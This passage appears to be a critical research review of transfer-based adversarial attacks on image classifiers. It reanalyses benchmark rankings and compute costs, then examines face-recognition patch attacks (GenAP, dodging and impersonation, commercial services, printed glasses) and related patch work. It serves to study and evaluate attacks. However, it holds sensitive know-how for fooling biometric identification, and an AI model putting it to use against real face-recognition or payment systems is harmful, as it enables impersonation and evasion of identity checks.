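$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N_eN_p+1}\Big[\nabla_x J\big(f_s(x),y\big)+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{o}\nabla_x J\big(f_s(o(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

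Wang and colleagues describe OPS as applying transformation operators to the substitute, but this pseudocode leaves the substitute's weights and layers unchanged. The descriptions are compatible because adding a transformation before a classifier changes the overall function of the original image, so each random transformation gives the attacker something like a new substitute.

### The ranking

The first column of figures below gives the benchmark's own averages, which include ResNet-50. The other columns exclude it.

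| Attack | Printed average | Seven ordinary targets | Five defences | All twelve targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| GNP | 43.6% | 42.7% | 33.6% | 38.9% |
| Variance tuning | 52.7% | 54.6% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| RAP | 53.6% | 58.4% | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 75.7% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

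Excluding the substitute, ResNet-50, lowers every average but leaves the order unchanged, because all seven attacks fool it on at least 98.7% of images. RAP leads variance tuning by only one point, and that lead depends on the target models. RAP does much better on VGG-16 (87.8% against 70.8%) and MobileNet-v2, while variance tuning does better on ViT (31.9% against 23.8%) and HGD (47.5% against 26.5%).

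The substitute's score matters more in close comparisons. Among the input transformations, DEM averages gradients over several resized copies of the image, while MFI mixes in fine detail from other photographs. DEM leads MFI by 68.1% to 67.8%, but without the score on the substitute, ResNet-50, they nearly tie at 65.5% and 65.6%.

Including the substitutes in the average matters most for ensembles, whose printed averages include four of them. A basic ensemble attack on the four convolutional networks has a printed average of 66.8%, but averages only 52.2% on the nine models outside the ensemble. With ResNet-50 as the only substitute, MI-FGSM averages 27.7% on the same nine models and MEF averages 69.7%. A strong regulariser with one substitute therefore transferred better than four substitutes without a strong regulariser, although MEF also computes more gradients.

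OPS has the highest average in the benchmark, but regularising the substitute gives a similar average against the defences. DRA fine-tunes the substitute so that its gradients better match the distribution of the training images. It averages 82.3% against the five defences, compared with 82.0% for OPS, and does better on the adversarially trained classifier (70.8% compared with 60.9%) and on randomised smoothing (85.7% compared with 69.4%). OPS does better on the seven ordinary targets, averaging 96.5% compared with 88.2% for DRA.

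### Later attacks that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues report that several later attacks, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, do not beat variance tuning. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after variance tuning, including GNP, do not beat it on the paper's printed averages. Among the input transformations, seven of the fifteen attacks listed after DEM (2020) have lower averages than DEM, and three of those seven also score below the original input-diversity attack.

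Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons. Some papers left out relevant baselines, and some compared a new input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. They recommend comparing methods within the same category, since an attacker can combine methods from different categories.

Zhao and colleagues had already documented a related problem in 2022. Papers on input augmentation often gave different attacks different numbers of random copies per step. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number, input diversity, the oldest method in the group, beat variance tuning and all the others. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, five copies and 50 steps, the results were:

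| Target | Input diversity | Variance tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8% | 67.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| VGG-19 | 99.1% | 92.5% |

In the 2026 benchmark, variance tuning scores 48.8% over the twelve targets and input diversity scores 45.6%. But input diversity uses only one transformed copy per step in this benchmark, while variance tuning samples a whole neighbourhood. DEM, which extends input diversity to several copies, reaches 65.5%. Variance tuning's lead over the original input diversity method therefore seems to come from extra gradients.

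In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier papers for testing mainly on convolutional networks, which share architectural biases. They tested twelve attacks on eighteen models from four families: convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which vary their computation with the image). Several rankings reversed between families. For example, the interaction penalty beat momentum on convolutional networks and transformers but lost to it on spiking and dynamic networks.

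Yu and colleagues' results for variance tuning also conflict with the 2026 benchmark. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and the same pixel limit, variance tuning did worse than MI-FGSM on 16 of the 17 other models, whereas in the benchmark it does better on all twelve targets. The difference may be partly due to run length, since they used 40 steps for their basic attack, and to the number and spread of sampled neighbours. Even under a shared protocol, the ranking of attacks can depend on the conditions chosen.

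### Ten steps do not cost the same

The benchmark runs the methods for the same number of steps, but one step of PGN requires 40 times as many gradients as one step of MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues report neither gradient counts nor run times, so the table below lists estimates of the compute per image based on the methods' usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps | Twelve targets |
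|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 33.1% |
| GNP | 2 | 20 | 38.9% |
| RAP, with eight inner steps | 9 | 90 | 49.8% |
| MEF | 20 | 200 | 75.7% |
| Variance tuning, with 20 neighbours | 21 | 210 | 48.8% |
| PGN | 40 | 400 | 68.2% |
| OPS | $N_eN_p+1$ | $10(N_eN_p+1)$ | 90.4% |

MEF's advantage over PGN and variance tuning still holds after this correction because it transfers better with similar or less compute. OPS is harder to judge because its lead over MEF might shrink if MEF used as many gradients. With ten noise patterns and ten transformations, OPS would need 101 gradients per step, or 1,010 per image.

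DRA's 85.8% over the twelve targets looks more impressive by this measure. The benchmark runs MI-FGSM on modified substitutes by default, and this takes only ten gradients per image once the substitute has been fine-tuned.

Like GNP, IE-FGSM uses two gradients per step, but it has no penalty on steep slopes. It averages the gradient at the current image with one at a point further along the same direction. Its mean over the twelve targets is 38.3%, against 38.9% for GNP. The second gradient, rather than the penalty, may therefore explain nearly all of GNP's gain over MI-FGSM.

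It is also unclear how much of PGN's success comes from its slope penalty. GRA, which also averages gradients over sampled neighbours but has no slope penalty, reaches 65.4%, close to PGN's 68.2%. Variance tuning averages over neighbours too but reaches only 48.8%, possibly because it samples a smaller region. Wang and colleagues conclude that flat regions tend to improve transfer, but the benchmark does not test this directly by running PGN with the same samples and no penalty.

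Equal step counts can also penalise methods designed for longer runs. PGN and MEF normally take ten or twenty steps, but RAP's original experiments used 400 and started the inner search only after step 100. A ten-step run with that late start would end before the inner search, which distinguishes RAP, had begun. RAP's large lead over MI-FGSM in the benchmark suggests that the search did run, either from the first step or in a run longer than the stated ten steps. If RAP ran for ten steps, the benchmark used about 90 gradients per image, compared with about 2,800 in the original experiments, so its score is weak evidence of how it performs at full length.

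In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argued that evaluators should give every attack the same running time, because an attacker has limited time and no reason to care about the number of steps. In their comparison of targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MI-FGSM with input diversity after 100 steps. But MI-FGSM with input diversity ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch.

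A fair equal-compute test would let each method divide its compute between steps and transformed copies in whatever way works best for it, but none of these evaluations does this systematically. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within ten steps and that more steps can reduce their transfer. Giving MI-FGSM 400 steps to match PGN's compute would therefore be a poor choice. Computing gradients on 40 transformed copies in each of ten steps would probably work better.

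The attacker also has to choose the number of steps without seeing the target's response. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the substitute on almost every image very early, while success on the target kept rising. But against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps even though the loss on the substitute kept growing. Neither success on the substitute nor its loss reliably showed when to stop.

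### Which errors the protocol fixes

The fixed step count prevents testers from picking the best stopping point from results on the target, as happened in the 2020 tests of the interaction penalty. But the attacks' other settings may still favour the protocol's targets, because many developers tested their methods on the same image set and on familiar networks such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Any tuning they did there would carry over.

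Testing against four transformers and five defences largely addresses the complaint about similar targets. Relying on one main substitute is a bigger weakness, because a ranking based on an ordinary ResNet-50 cannot show reversals like the one Jiang and Chen found with an adversarially trained substitute.

The benchmark's scores for defences also include mistakes that the attack did not cause, because every attacked image that a target misclassifies is counted, even if the target would have misclassified it anyway. Zhao and colleagues reported that one of their adversarially trained classifiers misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images, and MI-FGSM's success rate against it was 22.6%. In the 2026 benchmark, all 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained classifier. Even weak attacks score close to 40%, so most of these successes are probably errors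 the classifier would have made without an attack.

Attacks under the same pixel limit can also produce perturbations of different sizes, because some push more pixels to the limit. Zhao and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average squared pixel change grows. It was 28.1 decibels for the plain iterative attack and 24.9 for MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM's typical pixel change was about 45% larger. This supports the earlier suspicion that momentum works partly by enlarging the perturbation. However, Yu and colleagues found little correlation between a perturbation's Euclidean size and how well it transfers, so size is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

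Wang and colleagues recommend saving attacked images as PNG or JPG files before testing, because some studies test images with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files can't store. They also recommend newer pre-trained ResNet weights, which are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. Strong augmentation made substitutes much worse on CIFAR-10, so changing the substitute's weights could lower success rates and perhaps alter the ranking.

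### Targeted attacks change the order

Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks. They do not test GNP, RAP, PGN, MEF or variance tuning in this setting, so the ranking of flatness methods applies only to untargeted attacks.

The tests include OPS and four other transformation methods developed for untargeted attacks. L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, DeCoWA warps it, and STM mixes in a restyled copy of it.

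| Attack | Untargeted, seven ordinary targets | Targeted, seven ordinary targets | Targeted, five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% | 47.9% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 18.5% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% | 3.6% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% | 4.6% |

On ordinary targets, OPS drops from first to fourth among these five methods, while L2T keeps most of its success. OPS also fools the substitute on only 84.4% of images, compared with at least 99.9% for the other four. Its randomness may therefore leave the attack underfitted when it has to produce a particular label.

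OPS's scores on the defences are strange. It reaches 45.2% on the adversarially trained classifier, where no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.3%, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Its five defence scores resemble those of strong untargeted attacks. A scoring error that counted any misclassification as a success would explain them, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The results on undefended models are a safer basis for comparison.

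In Wang and colleagues' results, transformation methods designed for targeted attacks have a lower average over the thirteen models than the untargeted ones, although the paper states that they generally do better. The four targeted methods average 20.7% and the five others 31.9%, or 30.4% without OPS. The best of the four, Everywhere, which attacks many small regions of the image at once, averages 41.3%, compared with 56.6% for L2T.

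Results for attacks on intermediate features differ even more between untargeted and targeted tests. BFA leads the untargeted tests of alternative loss functions at 71.6% but averages 4.3% in the targeted tests. Its loss mainly suppresses features that support the correct class, which does not necessarily move the image towards a particular wrong class. CFM, which was designed for targeted attacks, averages 37.7% in the targeted tests. It randomly mixes the attacked image's features with those of clean images, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a regulariser against overfitting.

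The targeted tests also contain the benchmark's clearest case of overfitting to several substitutes. The basic ensemble attack succeeds on at least 98.9% of images against ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but on at most 0.9% against any transformer.

Some targeted results may reflect poor settings. The logit-margin attack reaches only 56.5% on ResNet-50, the substitute, whereas *Logit Margin Matters* reported 71.8% after 300 steps on a target the attacker had not used. That paper's attack had extra regularisers, but leaving them out would not normally make the substitute harder to fool.

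### No evidence on patches

The benchmark contains no adversarial patches. Several methods have "patch" in their names, but they use patches of the image only during the calculation. The patch-wise iterative attack and the Random Patch Attack, which masks image regions to find important features, can both change the whole photograph within the same small limit on pixel changes. Wang and colleagues mention attacks on face recognition and object detection in their survey but do not test any.

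Their ranking can therefore only suggest hypotheses about patches, and testing those hypotheses requires new settings. PGN samples within $3\epsilon$ of the current image and MEF within $2\epsilon$, but a patch whose pixels can take any colour has no $\epsilon$ from which to set these distances. Patch attackers also often average the loss over many varied scenes already, so the random copies that help OPS may add less. But the unlimited colours could give the attacker more room to overfit, which would make regularisation matter more.

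## Face-recognition patches drawn from a generative model

The claim that patches need their own regularisers comes from research on face recognition. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, adapted momentum, input diversity and translation invariance to patches. They found that the resulting patches still transferred poorly and proposed drawing patches from a model that generates faces.

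### Dodging and impersonation

A face-recognition model $f$ turns a photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. It learns to give photographs of the same person similar vectors. If the vectors of two photographs form an angle $\theta$, then

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2^2=2-2\cos\theta .$$

The system accepts the photographs as the same person if the cosine is above a threshold. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries not to match their own reference photograph. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to match a photograph $x_t$ of someone else, using a patch $p$ inside a mask $m$:

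$$\min_p\;\big\|f_s\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p\big)-f_s(x_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Xiao and colleagues used a mask shaped like an eyeglass frame for most tests. They built patches on one of three openly available models (ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet) and tested them on the other two. Each test used 400 pairs of photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces, or from the higher-quality CelebA-HQ.

Each model uses the threshold that gives it the highest accuracy on 6,000 LFW pairs, half of which show the same person twice. A payment system would probably use a stricter threshold, because accepting a stranger costs more than rejecting a customer. Impersonation would then succeed less often.

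### The 2021 argument

To vary the size of the search space, Xiao and colleagues kept every patch pixel within $\epsilon$ of the image from which the optimisation starts. That image is normally the attacker's own face. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Momentum, input diversity and translation invariance help patches transfer, as they do for whole-image attacks.
2. Even with all three, transfer depends heavily on the starting image. An attacker who starts from the impersonated person's face finds patches that transfer much better.
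3. As $\epsilon$ grows, transfer rises and then falls, although a larger limit still allows every patch that a smaller one did.
4. The optimiser is therefore settling on patches that suit the substitute and few other models, which is overfitting.
5. Since the three existing techniques do not prevent this, patches need new regularisers.

The curve for $\epsilon$ comes from impersonation attacks built on ArcFace with 200 pairs from LFW. Success on both CosFace and FaceNet peaked at an $\epsilon$ of around 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, then fell. Raising $\epsilon$ enlarges the search space but leaves the models unchanged, so the fall is fairly strong evidence of overfitting.

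### Searching a face generator

The proposed remedy, GenAP ("generative adversarial patch"), is a manifold constraint. A generator $G$, trained on photographs of faces, turns a list of numbers $w$, called a latent code, into a picture of a face that need not exist. The attacker replaces the free pixels $p$ with $G(w)$ and searches over $w$:

$$\min_w\;\big\|f_s\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot G(w)\big)-f_s(x_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

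The attacker starts from a random code, generates a face, cuts out the eyeglass region and pastes it onto their own photograph. They then backpropagate through the substitute model and the generator to update the code. After 100 of these steps, the patch contains pieces of eyes, brows and skin instead of noise.

Xiao and colleagues wanted a generator with enough capacity to produce a patch that fools the substitute model, and enough structure that different models respond to its images in related ways. They expected facial features to provide this structure, since every face-recognition model has to respond to them.

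They tested this by changing the generator and the space of codes. Most versions use StyleGAN2, which has several spaces to search. Z is the random input, W is a learned transformation of it, and W+ allows a separate W code for each layer. Noise maps control fine detail. The table shows impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ with ArcFace as the substitute.

| Generator | Codes searched | ArcFace | CosFace |
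|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, untrained | W+ and noise | 26.25% | 1% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | W+ and noise | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | Its only latent space | 67.5% | 23.75% |
| StyleGAN, trained on faces | W+ and noise | 100% | 55% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Noise | 20.75% | 5% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Z | 41.75% | 11.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W | 95.75% | 47.75% |
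| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ | 100% | 57.5% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ and noise | 100% | 58.25% |

Patches from the car generator could fool ArcFace almost every time, but only 9.5% of them fooled CosFace. The older method, which optimises pixels directly, reached 36.75%. Restricting patches to the output of a generator can therefore make transfer worse if the generator produces the wrong kind of picture.

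Xiao and colleagues describe the manifold as low-dimensional, but this does not seem to explain the gains. The images that the latent codes can produce matter more than how many numbers the codes contain. Moving from Z to W to W+ gave the attacker more freedom and raised success on both ArcFace and CosFace. In the standard 1,024-pixel face version of StyleGAN2, W+ contains 9,216 numbers and the noise maps about 2.8 million, far more than the number of pixel values in an eyeglass frame.

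SemanticAdv, an earlier attack that slightly alters facial attributes, had too little capacity. When restricted to the eyeglass region, with ArcFace as the substitute model, it succeeded on 82% of 100 pairs against ArcFace and 19% against CosFace. GenAP succeeded on 100% and 51%, respectively.

### Impersonation between open models

The main comparison covers four methods. The simplest pastes the impersonated person's eye region onto the attacker without optimisation. The older method uses the three carried-over techniques and starts from the attacker's face, while a variant starts from the impersonated person's face. All figures are for CelebA-HQ.

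| Substitute and target | Pasting | Older method | Changed start | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to CosFace | 37% | 36.75% | 49.75% | 58.25% |
| ArcFace to FaceNet | 30% | 27.25% | 34.25% | 46.25% |
| CosFace to ArcFace | 47.25% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 65.75% |
| CosFace to FaceNet | 30% | 37.25% | 41.75% | 52.5% |
| FaceNet to ArcFace | 47.25% | 18% | 30% | 27.5% |
| FaceNet to CosFace | 37% | 22% | 33% | 24.5% |

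With ArcFace or CosFace as the substitute, GenAP beat the pixel method with the changed start by 8.5 to 13.25 points. The comparison is fairly demanding because Xiao and colleagues ran the pixel methods at $\epsilon=40$, the limit that had worked best on the targets in a separate test. A real attacker could not have used results on the targets to choose the limit.

The three methods ranked in the same order for respirator-shaped masks transferred from ArcFace to CosFace, with success rates of 31.25% for the older method, 42.5% with the changed starting point and 48.5% for GenAP. The order also held when the system had to pick the impersonated person out of a gallery of 400 people, where the rates were 12%, 25.75% and 34.25%.

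Patches optimised for 400 steps with the older method fooled ArcFace every time, but when transferred to CosFace they did no better than a pasted copy of the other person's eyes.

The exception is FaceNet, where GenAP patches transferred less often than patches from the changed start and fooled FaceNet itself on 90.25% of pairs, compared with 97.75%. On LFW, GenAP patches built on FaceNet did better on ArcFace (24.5% against 16.5%) and about equally well on CosFace. Xiao and colleagues note the weaker FaceNet results, but they also state that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting, which is untrue for patches built on FaceNet. Pasting beat those patches by 19.75 points on ArcFace and 12.5 on CosFace. A face generator cannot compensate for a substitute model that measures similarity between faces too differently from the target model.

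### Dodging, where the older regularisers often backfired

GenAP's largest gains came in dodging. The table gives success rates on CelebA-HQ with and without input diversity and translation invariance, though Xiao and colleagues added only input diversity to GenAP.

| Substitute and target | Momentum only | With both additions | GenAP | GenAP with input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to CosFace | 18% | 29.75% | 61% | 50.5% |
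| ArcFace to FaceNet | 64.75% | 70.5% | 93.75% | 86% |
| CosFace to ArcFace | 4.75% | 0.25% | 53.75% | 36.5% |
| CosFace to FaceNet | 69.5% | 49.25% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| FaceNet to ArcFace | 2.5% | 0.25% | 35.75% | 21% |
| FaceNet to CosFace | 21% | 15.25% | 34.75% | 19.5% |

Xiao and colleagues describe the additions as helpful, but across the two photograph collections the additions reduced dodging success in eight of twelve transfers between open models. They improved it only when ArcFace was the substitute. Adding input diversity to GenAP reduced dodging success in all twelve. The description fits impersonation with pixel patches better, where the additions lowered transfer in only three of twelve cases.

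These losses weaken the premise that whole-image techniques carry over to patches. In one sense they support the conclusion, because techniques that can reduce transfer cannot replace a working regulariser. But they also make the diagnosis of overfitting less certain, since more varied inputs should have helped an overfitted patch. Jiang and Chen's whole-image attacks showed a similar reversal when the substitute model changed.

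The settings may also exaggerate GenAP's lead. The main text gives $\epsilon=40$ for the pixel attacks, but the appendix, like the captions of its example pictures, gives 40 for impersonation and 255 for dodging. If the appendix is right, the dodging comparison used pixel attacks with no effective limit on the perturbation, a setting that had already proved poor for impersonation.

Dodging also needs a pasting baseline, because someone else's features can hide the attacker's identity without any optimisation. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, pasted a stranger's forehead onto photographs from LFW. The pasted forehead dodged FaceNet in 68.2% of cases but ArcFace in only 5.7%. GenAP's high dodging rates on FaceNet may therefore be largely due to the presence of another person's features. That explanation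 is less convincing for ArcFace, where GenAP patches built on CosFace dodged it in 53.75% of cases, although foreheads and eyeglass frames cover different features.

### Commercial services and printed glasses

In 2021 Xiao and colleagues also submitted attacked CelebA-HQ photographs to two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The figures below are for patches built on ArcFace and describe the services as they were then.

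| Goal and service in 2021 | Pasting | Older method | Changed start | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, Face++ | 24.25% | 19% | 25.25% | 34.25% |
| Impersonation, Aliyun | 9% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 17% |
| Dodging, Face++ | Not tested | 16.25% | Not applicable | 79.75% |
| Dodging, Aliyun | Not tested | 73.5% | Not applicable | 99% |

A patch may fail on a commercial service without having overfitted to the substitute's weights, because the service detects, crops and resizes the face before passing it to the recognition model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) ran whole-image dodging attacks on ArcFace, then tested the images on the same model with a different face detector. For one attack, LowKey, success fell from 100% to 22% when the detector changed from MediaPipe to OpenCV, which crops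 faces differently. Optimising over several detectors and resizing methods improved transfer by up to 27%.

This may explain why, in the 2021 results, input diversity and translation invariance often reduced dodging on the open models yet raised it in all twelve tests on the commercial services. With ArcFace as the substitute, the dodging rate on Aliyun rose from 18% to 73.5%. Random resizing may have prepared the patches for an unfamiliar crop. Adding it to GenAP, however, lowered dodging on Face++ from 79.75% to 66%. Facial features may be coarse enough to survive a change of crop without random resizing.

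In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses meant to impersonate three people in turn, and Xiao and colleagues took 100 video frames for each. They built the patches on ArcFace and measured cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, on the other two models.

| Model and method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, changed start | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| CosFace, GenAP with input diversity | 27.2 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
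| FaceNet, changed start | 23.3 | −3.9 | 32.2 |
| FaceNet, GenAP with input diversity | 22.8 | 24.6 | 33.4 |

GenAP gave the higher similarity in five of six cases, so some of its advantage survived printing and photography. But the paper reports no success rates for this test, so it is unclear how often the glasses would have fooled either model. The frames also come from one face, so even a hundred of them give little evidence of how well the glasses would work for other attackers.

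### Do patches need their own regularisers?

The conclusion that patches need new regularisers implies that patches overfit in a way that whole-image attacks do not, or at least more severely. Xiao and colleagues did not run a whole-image attack on the same faces and models with the same settings. The nearest earlier counterpart to their curve is a whole-image experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which transfer grew steadily up to $\epsilon=40$. Patch transfer also rose until about 40 and fell only at higher limits, which Dong and colleagues did not test, so the two results do not establish a difference between patches and whole-image attacks.

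Whole-image attacks seldom use perturbations larger than 40, because the changes become obvious. Their transfer might also fall at 100 or 200. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of face-recognition models, would allow a fair comparison on faces, since it plots success against perturbation size for whole-image transfer attacks on 15 models.

The appendix to the 2021 paper has stronger evidence that patches differ from whole-image attacks. Xiao and colleagues placed a square patch in the centre of ImageNet photographs and tried to make classifiers give a randomly chosen wrong label. With the three carried-over techniques, a patch of 120 by 120 pixels fooled the substitute, ResNet-101, on every image but fooled DenseNet-121 on only 1.2%. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, whole-image targeted attacks with the same techniques transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on 74.9% of images after 400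 steps.

The gap is too large to ignore, but the experiments differ in more than the attacked region. The patch leaves 71% of the photograph unchanged, so the original object often remains in view. The substitute models also differ, and the patch attack again ran at $\epsilon=255$. Lowering that limit would have been an obvious test, given the results of the face experiments.

The evidence on starting images is also harder to interpret than it appears, because the pixel limit applies around the starting image. At $\epsilon=40$, changing the start therefore changes which patches the attacker can use, and all the patches allowed around the new start resemble the impersonated person's eyes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the better patch lies outside the original search space at this limit. They reply that it lies inside the space at $\epsilon=255$, where the older method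 transfers even less well than at 40.

That result shows that the older method fails to find patches that would transfer better. It does not show that a poor starting point caused this failure, because the new starting point also supplies information about the other person's face. That person's eyes, pasted in without optimisation, already fool CosFace on 37% of pairs. Starting from a stranger's face would have separated the benefit of a different starting point from the benefit of resembling the right person. GenAP starts from a random code, so its results do not depend on an initial resemblance.

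The weakest part of the argument is the inference that patches need new regularisers because three techniques were not enough. Xiao and colleagues did not try using several substitutes, retraining the substitute or penalising interactions, although researchers had proposed all three for whole images by 2020. The flatness attacks RAP, PGN and MEF came later. Any of these might have reduced the overfitting without a method made for patches. The experiments support the narrower claim that these face patches overfit under three common regularisers and that a face generator helped when the substitute was ArcFace or CosFace.

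### Structure or information about the goal

GenAP might help because natural-looking images transfer well, or because the generator makes it easy to draw the features the target model responds to. The appendix's tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers provide evidence about which explanation is right. In these tests, the generator can produce a picture of a requested class, such as a ship, and the attacker wants classifiers to assign that class. The table shows attack success averaged over four classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the substitute.

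| Patch width and share of image | Older method | Picture of the class, not optimised | Generator fixed to the class | Generator not fixed to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels, 6% | 16.4% | 3.8% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| 12 pixels, 14% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 48.6% | 19.5% |
| 16 pixels, 25% | 30.5% | 32.1% | 80.1% | 25.6% |
| 24 pixels, 56% | 32.7% | 79.1% | 98.9% | 38.9% |

The generator clearly beats the older method only when the attacker fixes it to the desired class. Without that information, it does worse at the three smaller sizes. The comparison is confounded because the last version searches W+ and noise instead of Z, and it fools even the substitute on only 13% to 46% of images. It therefore fails partly because of limited capacity or poor optimisation.

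At the largest size, the patch covers more than half of the image, and an unaltered picture of the class succeeds 79.1% of the time. Classifying an image as "ship" when a ship fills most of it is hardly an error. At 12 pixels, the optimised patch succeeds almost four times as often as the unaltered picture, so the picture's content is a less convincing explanation. Both the content and the search contribute to the patch's success.

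On ImageNet, with BigGAN as the generator, the manifold constraint produced the trade-off expected of a regulariser. With a 120-pixel patch, it lowered the attack's success rate on the substitute from 100% to 73.5% but raised the average rate on three other classifiers from 0.8% to 16.5%.

### The same constraint on whole images

If manifold constraints were a remedy for a problem peculiar to patches, they should add little to whole-image attacks. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested such an attack on ImageNet classifiers. Their method, LTA, uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a latent code, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. The attacker starts from the photograph's own code and searches for a code $w$ that maximises

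$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J\big(f_s(t(D(w))),y\big)\big]-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,|D(w)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $t$ is a random resize and crop, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The second term penalises pixels that change by more than $\epsilon$. Every ten steps, the attacker blurs the change in the code to suppress small artefacts. Shaar and colleagues ran 150 steps with four transformed copies in each.

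With ResNet-50 as the substitute, LTA averaged 88.7% on the eight other classifiers, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the strongest of seven rival attacks. The whole gain came from transformers, where LTA averaged 86.5% and BFA averaged 72.8%. On three of the four convolutional targets, the feature-based attack P2FA beat LTA by 2.5 to 6.4 points. Against five defences, LTA averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best rival.

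LTA's perturbations were also larger than those of most rivals. The penalty does not enforce the stated limit of 16/255. Even if every pixel exceeded the limit by 10/255, the penalty at $\lambda=10$ would be only about 0.4, which a modest rise in the classification loss could outweigh. Any perturbation within the limit has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 24.05 decibels, but LTA averaged 22.26, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255. P2FA averaged 26.92 decibels, or about 11/255. Raising LTA's nominal limit from 4/255 to 32/255 hardly affected its success, which is consistent with the penalty having little influence.

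Perturbation size does not fully explain how well these attacks transfer. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model as its generative prior, made large perturbations (23.31 decibels on average), but its average success rate on the same eight classifiers was only 45.9%, about half that of LTA. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the optimisation procedure matters as well as the prior.

They attribute LTA's transfer to smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which should affect many models and survive resizing. Their measurements show that LTA's changes are smoother than those of competing attacks. But when they added blurring of the code to the plain latent search, success fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. Blurring also made the perturbations smaller, so this test cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of size. A pixel attack with the same transformations and measured distortion would be a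 fairer comparison.

Manifold constraints can therefore be used for whole images as well as patches, although their advantage for whole images will remain uncertain until someone compares attacks of equal size. The two uses also require different things of the generator. LTA starts from the attacked photograph and only has to make the classifier's label wrong, so a general image model is enough. GenAP has to build a particular person's features inside a small region, which may be why a generator of cars failed.

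### Simpler restrictions on colour and shape

An attacker can also restrict a patch without a generator. Kaznacheev and colleagues built a forehead patch from soft elliptical blobs, using only ArcFace's similarity scores to choose each blob. They required the patch to be grey and symmetrical, then removed one restriction at a time. The table gives dodging rates on LFW.

| Patch | ArcFace (substitute) | FaceNet |
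|---|---|---|
| Grey and symmetrical | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Colour allowed | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Asymmetry allowed | 65.4% | 68.5% |
| Grey and symmetrical, without restarts | 58.0% | 68.7% |

Allowing colour weakened the attack by 10.6 points on the substitute and 28.2 on FaceNet, so the restriction to grey seems to help transfer in particular. Symmetry helped the attack by similar amounts on both models. Since the search picks blobs at random and has a fixed budget, a smaller space also makes good patches easier to find. Restarting the search from a blank patch also helped the attack on both models, which suggests that a poor run can produce a weak attack without overfitting.

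Shape is another restriction that needs no generator. In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied patches for palmprint recognition, which identifies people by the lines and ridges of the hand. They compared a 27-by-27-pixel square with a cross whose arms were 40 pixels long and 10 wide. The areas are nearly equal, at 729 and 700 pixels, but the cross reaches across more of the palm and interrupts more of its lines.

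In the strictest transfer test, Liu and colleagues built each patch on six models and tested it on a seventh.

| Unseen target | Square | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 91.03% | 92.97% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.15% | 96.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.47% | 85.30% |
| VGG-16 | 99.18% | 89.50% |
| CompNet | 60.98% | 98.71% |
| CCNet | 7.95% | 79.25% |
| CO3Net | 72.49% | 96.70% |

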